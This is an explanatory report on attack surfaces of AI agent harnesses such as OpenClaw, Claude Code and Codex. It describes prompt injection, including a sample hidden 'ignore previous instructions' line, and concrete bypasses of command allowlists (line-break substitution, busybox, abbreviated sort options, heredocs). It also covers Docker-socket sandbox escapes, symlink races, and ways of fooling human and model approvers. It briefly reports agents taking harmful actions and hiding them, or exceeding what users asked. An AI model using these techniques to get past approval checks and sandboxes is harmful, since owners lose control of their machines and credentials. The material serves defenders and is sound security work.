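# Agent harnesses as an attack surface: terminals, skills, protocol connectors and messaging channels

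## What an agent harness is and where outsiders can reach it

An agent harness is the software that runs an AI model in a loop, gives it tools and context, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it needs the harness to open a file, start a program or send a message. With a harness, the model becomes an agent, a system that can work through a task on a computer for its owner (the person or organisation it should serve).

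*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models. A programmer largely fixes the order of steps in ordinary software, but an agent's model chooses the next step based on the text it has received, so anyone who can influence that text can influence the steps. An agent's attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can feed it input or make it act, grows with its flexibility. Kim and colleagues note that a simple chatbot has only one route of attack, from the user's input to the model's output. Tools, stored memories and outside documents all add further routes.

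### OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and the coding harnesses

Much of the public evidence on harness security concerns OpenClaw, an open-source harness that owners install on their own machines and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps. Peter Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot in November 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for a different name, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. The project became Moltbot in January 2026, then OpenClaw on 29 January. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) records that within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. A star is a kind of bookmark, so the figure measures attention better than use. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now develops the software, according to OpenClaw's project page.

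Hermes Agent, which the AI company Nous Research released in February 2026, follows much the same pattern. Its gateway connects to more than 20 messaging platforms, according to the company's *Gateway Internals*.

Coding harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in the first half of 2025, started out in the programmer's terminal, where they read a code repository, edit files and run tests. HiddenLayer's *A Security Framework for Coding Agents and their Harnesses* (2026) argues that the harness, and not only the model, has become the main attack surface of coding agents. HiddenLayer, a security vendor, has an interest in saying so, but the way a harness works gives the argument considerable support.

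### One request, from the phone and back

Suppose an owner is travelling and texts their OpenClaw agent over Telegram to ask how much disk space is free on their home computer.

The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that links the harness to one messaging app. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the adapter refuses any sender not on an allowlist, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and queues it at the gateway. The gateway is a single long-running server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds all the messaging connections, and the owner's other apps and devices also connect to it.

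Next the harness assembles the context. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send everything each time: OpenClaw's standing instructions, the text of the skills in use, any background files the owner has set to load, the earlier conversation and, finally, the question about disk space. All this goes into the context window, the text the model reads before it produces its next output.

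The model cannot look at the disk itself, so it produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool (here, the one that runs commands) and supplies the details (a command that lists free space). Before anything runs, the harness checks that the details fit the format the tool expects, and a plug-in can still block the call, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. The command runner then compares the command with an allowlist, checks whether the owner has approved it, and runs it either directly on the machine or inside a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks the command can reach.

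The harness adds the command's output to the context and calls the model again. This time the model answers in an ordinary sentence, and the harness saves the exchange and sends the reply back through Telegram. Hermes Agent runs the same cycle. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes a loop that builds the prompt, calls the model, runs any tool calls, appends the results, and repeats until the model returns a final text. A harder request takes more rounds, sometimes very many. OpenClaw's default time limit for a single model attempt is 48 hours.

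In a default OpenClaw installation, the approval check and the sandbox are both off, so commands run on the owner's machine without any approval prompt. The maintainers defend the lack of prompts as intentional in OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. Unless the owner changes these settings, the disk-space command, like any other, goes more or less straight from the model's output to the computer.

### What the owner relies on each part to do

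The disk-space request used neither of the two usual ways of extending an agent. A skill is a folder with written instructions, and often scripts, that teaches an agent a task. A protocol connector is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through a shared standard, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP). With those added, the parts and their ways in look like this:

| Part | What the owner relies on it to do | Where outside input comes in |
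|---|---|---|
| Channel adapter | Identify senders correctly and turn strangers away | Messages from anyone who can find the agent's account |
| Gateway | Admit only authorised apps and devices, and route messages and commands correctly | Network connections to the server |
| Context and memory | Give the model a true record of its instructions and past work | Web pages, emails and files the agent has read |
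| Skills | Teach the task they advertise and nothing else | Whoever wrote the skill |
| Protocol connectors | Describe outside tools honestly and return sound data | Whoever runs the service, or can write to it |
| Command runner | Run only what the owner's rules permit | Tool calls the model produces after reading outside text |
| Sandbox | Keep a bad command away from everything else | Programs that run inside it |

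These parts have very different levels of authority. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw trusts the text of an installed skill as much as the owner's own instructions. A web page should have no authority, but its text enters the same context window. A trust boundary is a line beyond which a system must check input before acting on it. OpenClaw draws only one around each gateway, so everyone who can message an agent with tools can use those tools through it. The maintainers advise deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assuming throughout that outsiders can manipulate the model.

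### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

That last assumption comes from the way language models work. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow someone other than its owner, and it is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden line as an instruction.

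David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn colleagues against equating prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which input to a website runs as a database command. Both attacks exploit a confusion between data and instructions. SQL injection can be fully prevented because a database handles the two differently, so programmers can send the input separately and it never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

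Developers have tried to add the division afterwards. They wrap text in role tags that mark its source, such as the user or a tool, and train the model not to follow instructions in tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine how the model internally represents the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they tagged real user messages as tool output. In all four models they examined, the classifier still rated the text as 76% to 88% likely to be the user's and never more than 20% likely to come from a tool, so the models were going by how the text sounded.

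This misreading also predicted whether attacks on agents succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command registered least like user text and 70% when it registered most like it. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the largest commercial models.

A harness can add its own labels. OpenClaw puts boundary markers around outside content and removes strings that some models would mistake for real role tags. The markers help, but they are text in the same stream as the outside content, so an outsider can try to imitate them. HiddenLayer's researchers got the coding tool Cursor to accept planted instructions as the user's by wrapping them in the tag Cursor used for user queries.

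Checking senders solves only part of the problem for an agent's owner. Even if nobody else can message the agent, search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry commands, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*. The question about disk space brought in no outside text, but a request to summarise the morning's email would have put text from every sender into the context window. David C advises planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

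### How often injection works

Newer models resist injection far better than this account might suggest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. However, contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have.

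Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, gives results on a fixed set of attacks drawn from such contests. An attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success. Fixed attacks understate the risk, though, because a real attacker adapts. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, also trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 tries at each scenario against Fable 5.1. The program succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and in 18 when detectors inspected tool results before the model acted on them. Anthropic describes the set-up as deliberately permissive, which is fair, but an attacker who can send email in bulk could easily make 200 tries.

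In the same test, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, from a lower tier of Anthropic's range, in only 7 of the 40 scenarios without the detectors. This complicates the common advice, which OpenClaw gives owners, to use the best model they can get, on the grounds that resistance rises with capability within a model family.

The most hopeful result comes from web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 reports that browser attacks developed against an older model still work on recent ones without additional safeguards, so the software around the model accounts for some of Opus 5's success.

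### How injection differs from an ordinary flaw

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in code that a programmer can correct. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes one in *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. OpenClaw has a tool that lets the model change the gateway's settings, and a guard was supposed to block changes to the sensitive ones. The guard relied on a list of protected settings that developers maintained by hand and didn't keep up to date as the software gained new settings. A model under an intruder's influence could then change how commands ran or where credentials went. A repair to the guard reaches every owner who updates, but nobody can issue a comparable patch for the hidden line in the CV.

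OpenClaw's maintainers use this distinction when they sort reports. If a report shows only that someone manipulated the model, without getting past a policy, a login or a sandbox, they close it as not a vulnerability. That is a defensible way to run a bug tracker, but it means a short list of open flaws is not a measure of safety. The two kinds of problem can also combine, as they do in the guard. Injection can make the model act against its owner, and the coding mistake lets it reach settings that should have been off limits.

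### Taking over an agent, or running one

Everything so far concerns intruders who take over someone else's agent. Kim and colleagues sort them by access. Some can only plant content where the agent will find it, some can give it input directly, and a few have already got into its memory or model. Attackers in the first group have the least access, and they need no password or contact with the victim. Kim and colleagues consider this kind of attacker highly realistic.

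The other threat is an intruder who installs a harness and becomes its owner. Most of the protections described above then protect the intruder. The allowlist keeps strangers away from the intruder's agent, and the sandbox protects the intruder's computer. The remaining obstacles are the model's training to refuse and whatever checks the model's provider applies. Anthropic tested refusals separately, on Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. The model ran in Claude Code without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. It refused 90.3% of malicious requests, such as help with malware, and assisted with 98.4% of legitimate security tasks. An intruder can rephrase a refused request or switch models. OpenClaw also runs on models hosted on the user's own machine, where no provider monitors requests.

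## Terminals: how model output becomes a command, and how approval rules fail

The command runner is usually the most useful tool for an intruder who can get text in front of an agent's model, because a command can do nearly anything the owner's account can do on that machine. In a terminal, a person types a line, and a program called the shell interprets it, expands any shorthand and starts the programs it names. An agent uses the same shell, but the model writes the line, and the harness must determine whether to pass it to the shell.

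### From tool call to running process

Suwansathit and colleagues describe three steps in OpenClaw's command runner. First, the runner parses the command into separate programs and their arguments and checks each program against the allowlist. A line that runs two programs in a row passes only if both are on the list. Second, the runner looks for an earlier approval that covers the command and, depending on the settings, asks the owner if it finds none. Third, it starts the process. If no app is connected to receive the approval prompt, or nobody answers in time, the runner refuses the command by default, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*.

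The owner can answer "allow once", "allow always" or "deny". "Allow once" covers a single run of the exact request. OpenClaw records the command, its arguments, the folder it will run in and its environment (the settings a program inherits when it starts), so that nobody can substitute another command after the owner approves it. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to record the script file, and refuses to run it if the contents have changed.

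In OpenClaw, "allow always" saves a rule for later runs, which now covers the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. In early 2026 the rule saved the path of the approved program, so one approval could cover very different uses of it. Approvals for protocol connectors are still closer to that older behavior. When Codex runs inside OpenClaw, "allow always" on a connector's tool covers that tool with any arguments.

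In unattended mode, the harness runs commands without requiring an allowlist match or asking anyone for approval. This mode is OpenClaw's default. OpenClaw keeps one set of rules in the agent's configuration and another on the machine that runs the commands, and the stricter set normally applies, so an owner who has tightened both must loosen both to return to unattended mode.

### Three ways past the allowlist

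An allowlist assumes that the harness can tell from a command's text which program will run. Suwansathit and colleagues trace three bypasses to that assumption, all of which OpenClaw's developers patched between 22 and 24 February 2026 as if they were unrelated bugs. The checker judged a command by its text, but the shell has its own rules for interpreting that text, and the programs it starts have further rules for reading their arguments. Wherever those rules differed from the checker's, an attacker could write a command that passed the check but ran differently from how the checker had interpreted it.

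The checker and the shell treated line breaks differently. People can spread a long shell command over several lines by ending a line with a backslash, and the shell then deletes the backslash and the line break to join the pieces. Shells also have a notation, command substitution, that runs a second command inside the first. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28460* (2026) describes how an intruder could split the opening characters of that notation across such a break. The checker then found only an allowed program such as echo, which prints text, while the shell ran the hidden command. The patched checker rejects any command that contains a backslash followed by a line break.

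Another bypass used busybox, a single program file that contains many small programs, including a shell, and runs the one named in its first argument. OpenClaw already had a rule for wrappers, which are programs that start other programs. When an owner chose "allow always", it saved the inner program and ignored the wrapper. But its list of wrappers didn't include busybox, so an owner who chose "allow always" for one harmless command run through busybox's shell approved busybox itself and any later command an intruder could get the model to run the same way.

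OpenClaw lets its owner list "safe" programs, which run without an allowlist entry because they are supposed only to transform the text they receive. An owner might reasonably add sort, which puts lines of text in order. But sort can create temporary files when it handles large inputs, and its `--compress-program` option names another program to compress them, so whoever sets that option chooses a program for sort to start. OpenClaw's developers closed this route in version 2026.2.22, according to GitHub's security advisory *In OpenClaw, manually adding sort to tools.exec.safeBins could bypass allowlist approval* (2026).

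The fix lasted one release. GNU tools, the standard command-line programs on most Linux systems, accept any unambiguous abbreviation of a long option, so sort treats `--compress-prog` as `--compress-program`. The old check compared options only with the exact strings on its deny list, which included the full name but not the abbreviation, so it let the command through. Sort could then start the named program without any prompt to the owner.

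The new check expands abbreviated options itself before consulting the denied list. It compares `--compress-prog` with the beginnings of the options it recognises, finds a single match and substitutes the full name. That name is on the denied list, so the check withholds automatic approval. It also withholds approval when an abbreviation matches several options or none.

| Option passed to sort | Version 2026.2.21 | Version 2026.2.22 | Version 2026.2.23 |
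|---|---|---|---|
| `--compress-program` | Runs without asking | Asks the owner | Asks the owner |
| `--compress-prog` | Runs without asking | Runs without asking | Asks the owner |
| An unrecognised long option with a value attached | Runs without asking | Runs without asking | Asks the owner |

GitHub's *OpenClaw's tools.exec.safeBins sort long-option abbreviation bypass can skip exec approval* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected only owners who had tried to restrict their agents by turning on allowlist mode and requiring prompts for anything unlisted, and who had also added sort by hand.

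### Why a longer list of forbidden commands does not help

OpenClaw's record with wrappers is a good argument against repairing approval rules by adding each dangerous program or option to a list as it turns up. The February patch dealt with busybox and its relative toybox. At the end of March, GitHub's *OpenClaw has a gateway exec allowlist allow-always bypass via unregistered /usr/bin/script wrapper* (2026) reported the same mistake with script, a program that records a terminal session. In April another advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), reported another busybox flaw in versions released since the February patch.

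Approval rules have also failed in proprietary software. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's 2025 tests of a proprietary assistant that fixes bugs in code repositories. The assistant's developers allowed commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, but left out dangerous ones such as the command that deletes files. They allowed find, a file-search program, but banned the option that lets it start other programs. They missed another option that does nearly the same thing. They also allowed sed, a text-editing program that can start other programs through a little-known feature. The testers used these gaps to run commands of their own choosing on the servers that hosted the assistant.

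An intruder can bypass a list of forbidden commands if its maintainer overlooks one dangerous feature of any program on the machine. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the checker interpret a command the same way the shell will. The harness could instead pass the program and its arguments directly to the operating system, without a shell. That would have stopped the line-break trick, but `sort` would still have expanded its abbreviated options.

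OpenClaw's later fixes rely more on failing closed, which means refusing automatic approval when the check is inconclusive. The checker now rejects command substitution in allowlist mode and long options it does not recognise, according to the advanced part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. If it cannot determine what a wrapper will start, it saves no "allow always" rule. A feature the developers did not anticipate is therefore more likely to interrupt the owner than to let an intruder in.

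The checker also has to establish which file a name refers to. On Macs, an allowlist rule for echo once matched any program of that name, including one an intruder had placed in the current folder. OpenClaw now resolves the name to a file before approval and checks again just before launch. The run fails if someone has meanwhile put another program of the same name where the system will find it first. A February fix described by GitHub has the harness rebuild the command from the pieces it has analysed and run that version, so that the checked and executed commands are the same.

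These measures are sound, but they leave a lot to get right. Of the 31 OpenClaw flaws in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026), a bulletin from May, about a dozen let commands past the allowlist or the approval rules. One of them did not touch the command at all. It changed the settings that tell a shell where to find its start-up files, and the shell ran those files before it reached the command that the checker had approved. (An intruder with a stolen gateway token could at one time simply rewrite the approval list.)

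General-purpose interpreters are even harder to control with approval rules. An allowlist rule that accepts Python with any arguments permits almost anything, because the model can write the program that Python runs. OpenClaw has a setting that requires approval for code typed directly into a command, but it is off by default. The maintainers describe their tracking of script files as best-effort.

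### What the owner sees

When a check fails closed, the decision often passes to a person, who may have very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is of some use to an experienced programmer but very little to most other people.

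*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on files. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation. Even a programmer may be unable to judge that command from the prompt, because its effect depends entirely on the contents of the script.

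An attacker can also hide instructions from the person who approves the assistant's work. Eykholt and colleagues tested an assistant that started work when a repository owner put a special tag on a bug report. Its developers treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. The researchers put instructions inside an empty link in a report. GitHub displayed the link as blank space, but the assistant received the raw text, so even a careful owner could have read the whole report on screen without seeing the instructions.

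### What happens when prompts are frequent

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). This is weak evidence that they approve commands without checking them, because most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too.

The better evidence comes from a test in which people faced commands known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax, a website that reported Anthropic's results, the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less, and testers may be less careful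 than people with their own files at stake. Still, even the early rate is very low, given that many products treat human approval as the last safeguard.

Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time. The two rates do not measure the same thing, because people also reject plans that are badly engineered or don't do what the user asked. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that people judge better when a harness asks about a whole task at once, though they may.

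An attacker can also induce fatigue by flooding the approver with requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates this attack. With no limit on the number of prompts, the attack succeeded every time against a simulated approver. Limits cut the success rate to between 45% and 60%. A simulated approver is a weak substitute for a real person, but the result suggests that a harness should cap prompts and treat a sudden burst of them as a warning sign.

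When a user denies a request, agents look for another way to do the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that prompts should let users specify what a denial covers. An owner who stops an agent from reading a password file may intend to rule out only that file, or any step that needs the password. An ordinary "deny" button does not distinguish the two, so the agent may propose a different command for the same purpose, giving the owner another prompt to read.

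### Letting a model do the approving

Harness makers have responded by giving most individual decisions to a second model. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to review actions as the agent proposes them. In the test reported by Hyrax, it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance did not decline over a session.

Earlier results were less favorable. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports Anthropic's figures from March 2026. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests from inside the company, a tolerable rate. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. The 17% represents only about nine cases, so that rate is very uncertain. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic said that auto mode does not replace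 careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

The numbers suggest that the classifier does better than a tired person clicking through prompts. They don't show that it beats a person who reads each command properly, and a miss rate of around one in ten is high when an attacker can keep trying. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a benchmark in which automatic reviewers missed some escalations when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

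OpenClaw offers a similar reviewer as an option. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, commands that match the allowlist run at once, and the rest go to a reviewer model along with the folder, the names of the environment settings and the parser's analysis. The reviewer can approve a single run, and uncertain cases go to the owner. Because an intruder may have influenced the command, the reviewer is told to treat all of this material as untrusted, and if the text includes instructions on how to decide, the case goes to a person. This is sensible, but the reviewer is itself a language model, so prompt injection can work on it too.

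A harness can also reduce approval prompts by running commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, and approving them automatically. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The protection then depends on how well the owner has configured the sandbox.

### Defaults in current harnesses

Most people keep the settings they are given, so the defaults matter more than the options. They differ widely.

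| Harness | An ordinary command under default settings | When the harness seeks approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Runs on the owner's machine | Only if the owner tightens the policy |
| Claude Code on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Goes through the automatic reviewer | When the reviewer flags an action as risky |
| Claude Code on Enterprise plans and through the API | Waits for the user | Before running commands or changing files |
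| Codex | Runs inside a sandbox | When an action would go beyond the sandbox's limits |

Until August, Claude Code asked for permission by default on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who tired of approving prompts could either set up a sandbox, which takes work to maintain, or skip permissions altogether, which the company calls unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is meant as a compromise between the two.

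Codex runs commands in a sandbox and asks the user for approval when a command needs more than the sandbox allows, such as wider file access or a blocked network connection. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an automatic reviewer that can answer these requests in the user's place, without changing the sandbox's limits. If the reviewer refuses, the agent has instructions to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask.

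OpenClaw's maintainers considered making their reviewer the default but decided against it for now, saying that they want to protect people without taking away their choice. Owners can choose under either default, so the default affects those who never do. A programmer who moves from Codex to OpenClaw without reading the documentation loses both the sandbox and the prompts.

### Permitted commands with a bad purpose

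Suppose an owner writes an allowlist rule for git, the program programmers use to store and share versions of their code, so that the agent can save its work to the company's repository. A planted instruction then leads the model to send the same code to an intruder's repository. The rule allows this because the program is genuine and the options are ordinary. Suwansathit and colleagues point out more generally that the policy check receives a legitimate tool call and has no information about why the model made it. Better parsing would not help, but an approval prompt might, if it displayed the destination and the owner noticed that it was wrong.

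Steps that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. An owner could reasonably approve an agent reading customer records to answer one question and posting in a shared channel to answer another, but the agent could then post the records in the channel. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a prompt that links a new request to the agent's earlier actions and states their combined consequence. This requires the harness to identify which earlier actions matter, which is much harder than matching a program's name.

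OpenClaw's maintainers say that approval prompts reduce the risk of running something by accident but do not make files read-only. Once the owner approves a command, it can change any file that the sandbox or the machine's own permissions allow.

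## Sandboxes and stored credentials: what limits the damage

OpenAI explains that the operating system starts a sandboxed command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them. If the `sort` bypass had run in a sandbox, the program that `sort` started would have had the same restrictions as `sort`.

### What a sandbox restricts

Besides limiting access to files, other programs and the network, a sandbox can block some system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, when it needs to open a file, start a program or use the network.

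Some harnesses sandbox the agent with tools that come with the operating system. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how Codex used Apple's Seatbelt on Macs. On Linux it used two kernel features, Landlock to control file access and seccomp to block the system calls that open network connections.

Some harnesses run the agent's commands in a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own view of files, programs and the network, but it shares the kernel of the host, the computer it runs on. An intruder may therefore need only one kernel flaw to get from the container to the host. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so an intruder must also defeat the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computing, such as virtual machines, for code that agents write.

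Cursor and Codex both turn on a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox blocks network access and lets commands change files only in the active workspace. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs commands in a virtual machine that can reach only permitted internet addresses. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin found a way to take control inside that machine on Windows and remove the network limits. Anthropic does not consider this a security flaw, because the intruder must already be running code on the host. That is a fair answer if the sandbox is meant to protect the host from the agent.

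OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a sandbox that is off by default. When an owner turns it on, commands run in a Docker container with no network access, a read-only system disk and a separate working folder. The gateway still runs on the host, as do any commands the owner exempts.

### The Docker socket

Until February 2026, a few settings could undo this isolation. An owner can adjust the container, for instance by sharing a host folder with it, and OpenClaw passed these adjustments to Docker without checking them. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the mistake to an assumption that the settings could always be trusted, but a malicious plug-in, a tampered settings file or an agent able to write to the configuration could also change them.

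The most dangerous adjustment was sharing Docker's control socket, a file through which programs send requests to Docker's background service. That service normally has administrator rights on the host. An intruder in a container with access to the socket can ask Docker to start a second container with full privileges and the host's disk attached, and then read or change anything on the host without exploiting a kernel flaw. Other settings could put the container directly on the host's network or switch off some of the kernel's protections.

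OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.15. *CVE-2026-27002 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists its severity as 7.7 out of 10. The patch added 691 lines and removed 6. Of the new lines, 208 make up a module that checks each shared folder against a list of forbidden locations and rejects any that match or contain one.

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from the ratio that all the isolation came from Docker's defaults, and that OpenClaw did nothing to stop a setting from overriding them. Line counts are a crude measure, since patches often include tests, but a patch that deletes only six lines suggests there was hardly any earlier check to correct.

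A list of forbidden folders, like a list of forbidden commands, blocks only what someone thought to include. OpenClaw's list now includes common locations for cloud credentials and SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers. By default, OpenClaw also refuses to share any folder outside the agent's permitted workspaces. This rule is better because nobody has to foresee every dangerous folder.

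*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that agents in Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI could also reach Docker's socket on a Mac if the user had turned on network access. The sandbox restricted the agent's own programs, but Docker ran outside it and could give those programs access to the user's whole home folder.

The three vendors responded differently to nearly identical reports. Cursor fixed the problem and rated it high severity. OpenAI paid for the report but declined to issue a CVE number, saying that Codex's current permissions block such sockets unless the user allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk. That is a weak answer, because a user who turns on the network so an agent can install a package is unlikely to realise that this also exposes the home folder.

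### Claw Chain

On 22 April 2026 the data security company Cyera reported four OpenClaw flaws, which it later named Claw Chain. The maintainers published fixes the next day. Two of the flaws were in OpenClaw's support for OpenShell, a managed sandbox that owners can choose instead of Docker.

The attack works only if the intruder already has code running inside the OpenShell sandbox, perhaps through a malicious plug-in or prompt injection. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes how the intruder then reads secrets outside the sandbox, gains the owner's authority over the agent, and finally plants something on the host that keeps the access open. The name "Chain" is slightly misleading, because none of these steps depends on the one before. According to Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, an intruder with this initial access could exploit three of the four flaws at once, and the fourth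 only if the owner had turned on allowlist mode.

The two OpenShell flaws, one in reading files and one in writing them, were time-of-check to time-of-use races, in which an intruder changes something after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. OpenClaw checked that a file's path lay inside the permitted folder before using the file. Between the check and the use, an intruder could replace the file with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location.

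| Moment | Event | Where the path leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks to write to a file in the permitted folder | Inside the folder |
| 2 | OpenClaw checks the path and accepts it | Inside the folder |
| 3 | The intruder's program swaps the file for a symbolic link | Outside the folder |
| 4 | OpenClaw writes to the path and follows the link | Outside the folder |

To fix the flaw in reading, OpenClaw now opens the file first and then checks the opened file's real location, according to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026). Swapping the path once the file is open has no effect, because OpenClaw keeps using the file it opened. For writing, OpenClaw checks the real destination, rejects symbolic links and uses functions that confine the write to the permitted folder.

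Cyera rates the writing flaw 9.6 out of 10, while OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) gives it 5.3, or 6.0 on a newer scale. The lower scores reflect how hard the race is to win, which is reasonable. But they also depend on the assumption that the damage stays within the flawed component, which is hard to accept for a write that lands outside a sandbox.

OpenClaw's developers had dealt with a similar race condition weeks earlier. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026), published in March, describes sandbox code that checked a file's final destination but not the folder where it first made a temporary copy, so an intruder could redirect the copy.

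The third Claw Chain flaw let a program claim the owner's authority. OpenClaw runs a local MCP service for programs on the same machine and reserves some of its functions for the owner. The service checked each program's login token, but it relied on a label that the program could set itself to decide whether the program was acting for the owner. A program with an ordinary token could therefore change the gateway's settings or schedule tasks. According to GitHub, OpenClaw now issues separate tokens for owners and others and ignores the label. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) reported another way for non-owners to bypass the owner-only rules on the same service.

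The remaining flaw resembled the allowlist bypasses. Shell commands can include a block of text called a heredoc. Unless the heredoc's opening marker is quoted, the shell replaces any variable names in the text with their values, which can include secret keys. OpenClaw's checker did not account for this, so a permitted command could print a secret. The checker now rejects such replacements, according to GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026).

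Cyera says the exposure is live, citing scans that found tens of thousands of OpenClaw servers on the public internet. Those scans are weak evidence of how many servers the two race conditions affected, because only owners who had chosen OpenShell were vulnerable to them. A default installation has no sandbox.

### Where harnesses keep keys and tokens

An agent usually needs credentials to do useful work. An API key identifies a customer to an online service, and a login token lets software act in someone's account without their password. Harnesses and their owners keep these credentials in settings files, environment variables or ordinary files on disk.

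Keys can leak from both container settings and project files. OpenClaw's container does not inherit the host's environment, so an owner may add a skill's API key to the container's settings, where anyone with access to Docker can read it. Programmers also often keep keys in a project file named `.env`. Docker describes an agent that needs only a key's name but opens this file to find it, which loads the key itself into the context window. The model may then copy the key into a test or a published file.

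Docker cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the rate of public GitHub code overall. The comparison does not prove that agents cause the difference, since the people who use them may also be less experienced. Docker also sells a product meant to address the problem.

A sandbox around the command runner may not cover the rest of the harness. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports a flaw in the desktop version of Claude Code. If a user asked Claude to review a malicious web page from a code repository, a script in the page could run in the preview pane, read SSH keys and cloud credentials, and send them out without a permission prompt. Anthropic's first patch left another way to exploit the flaw, which a later version fixed.

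### Why a perfect sandbox is not enough

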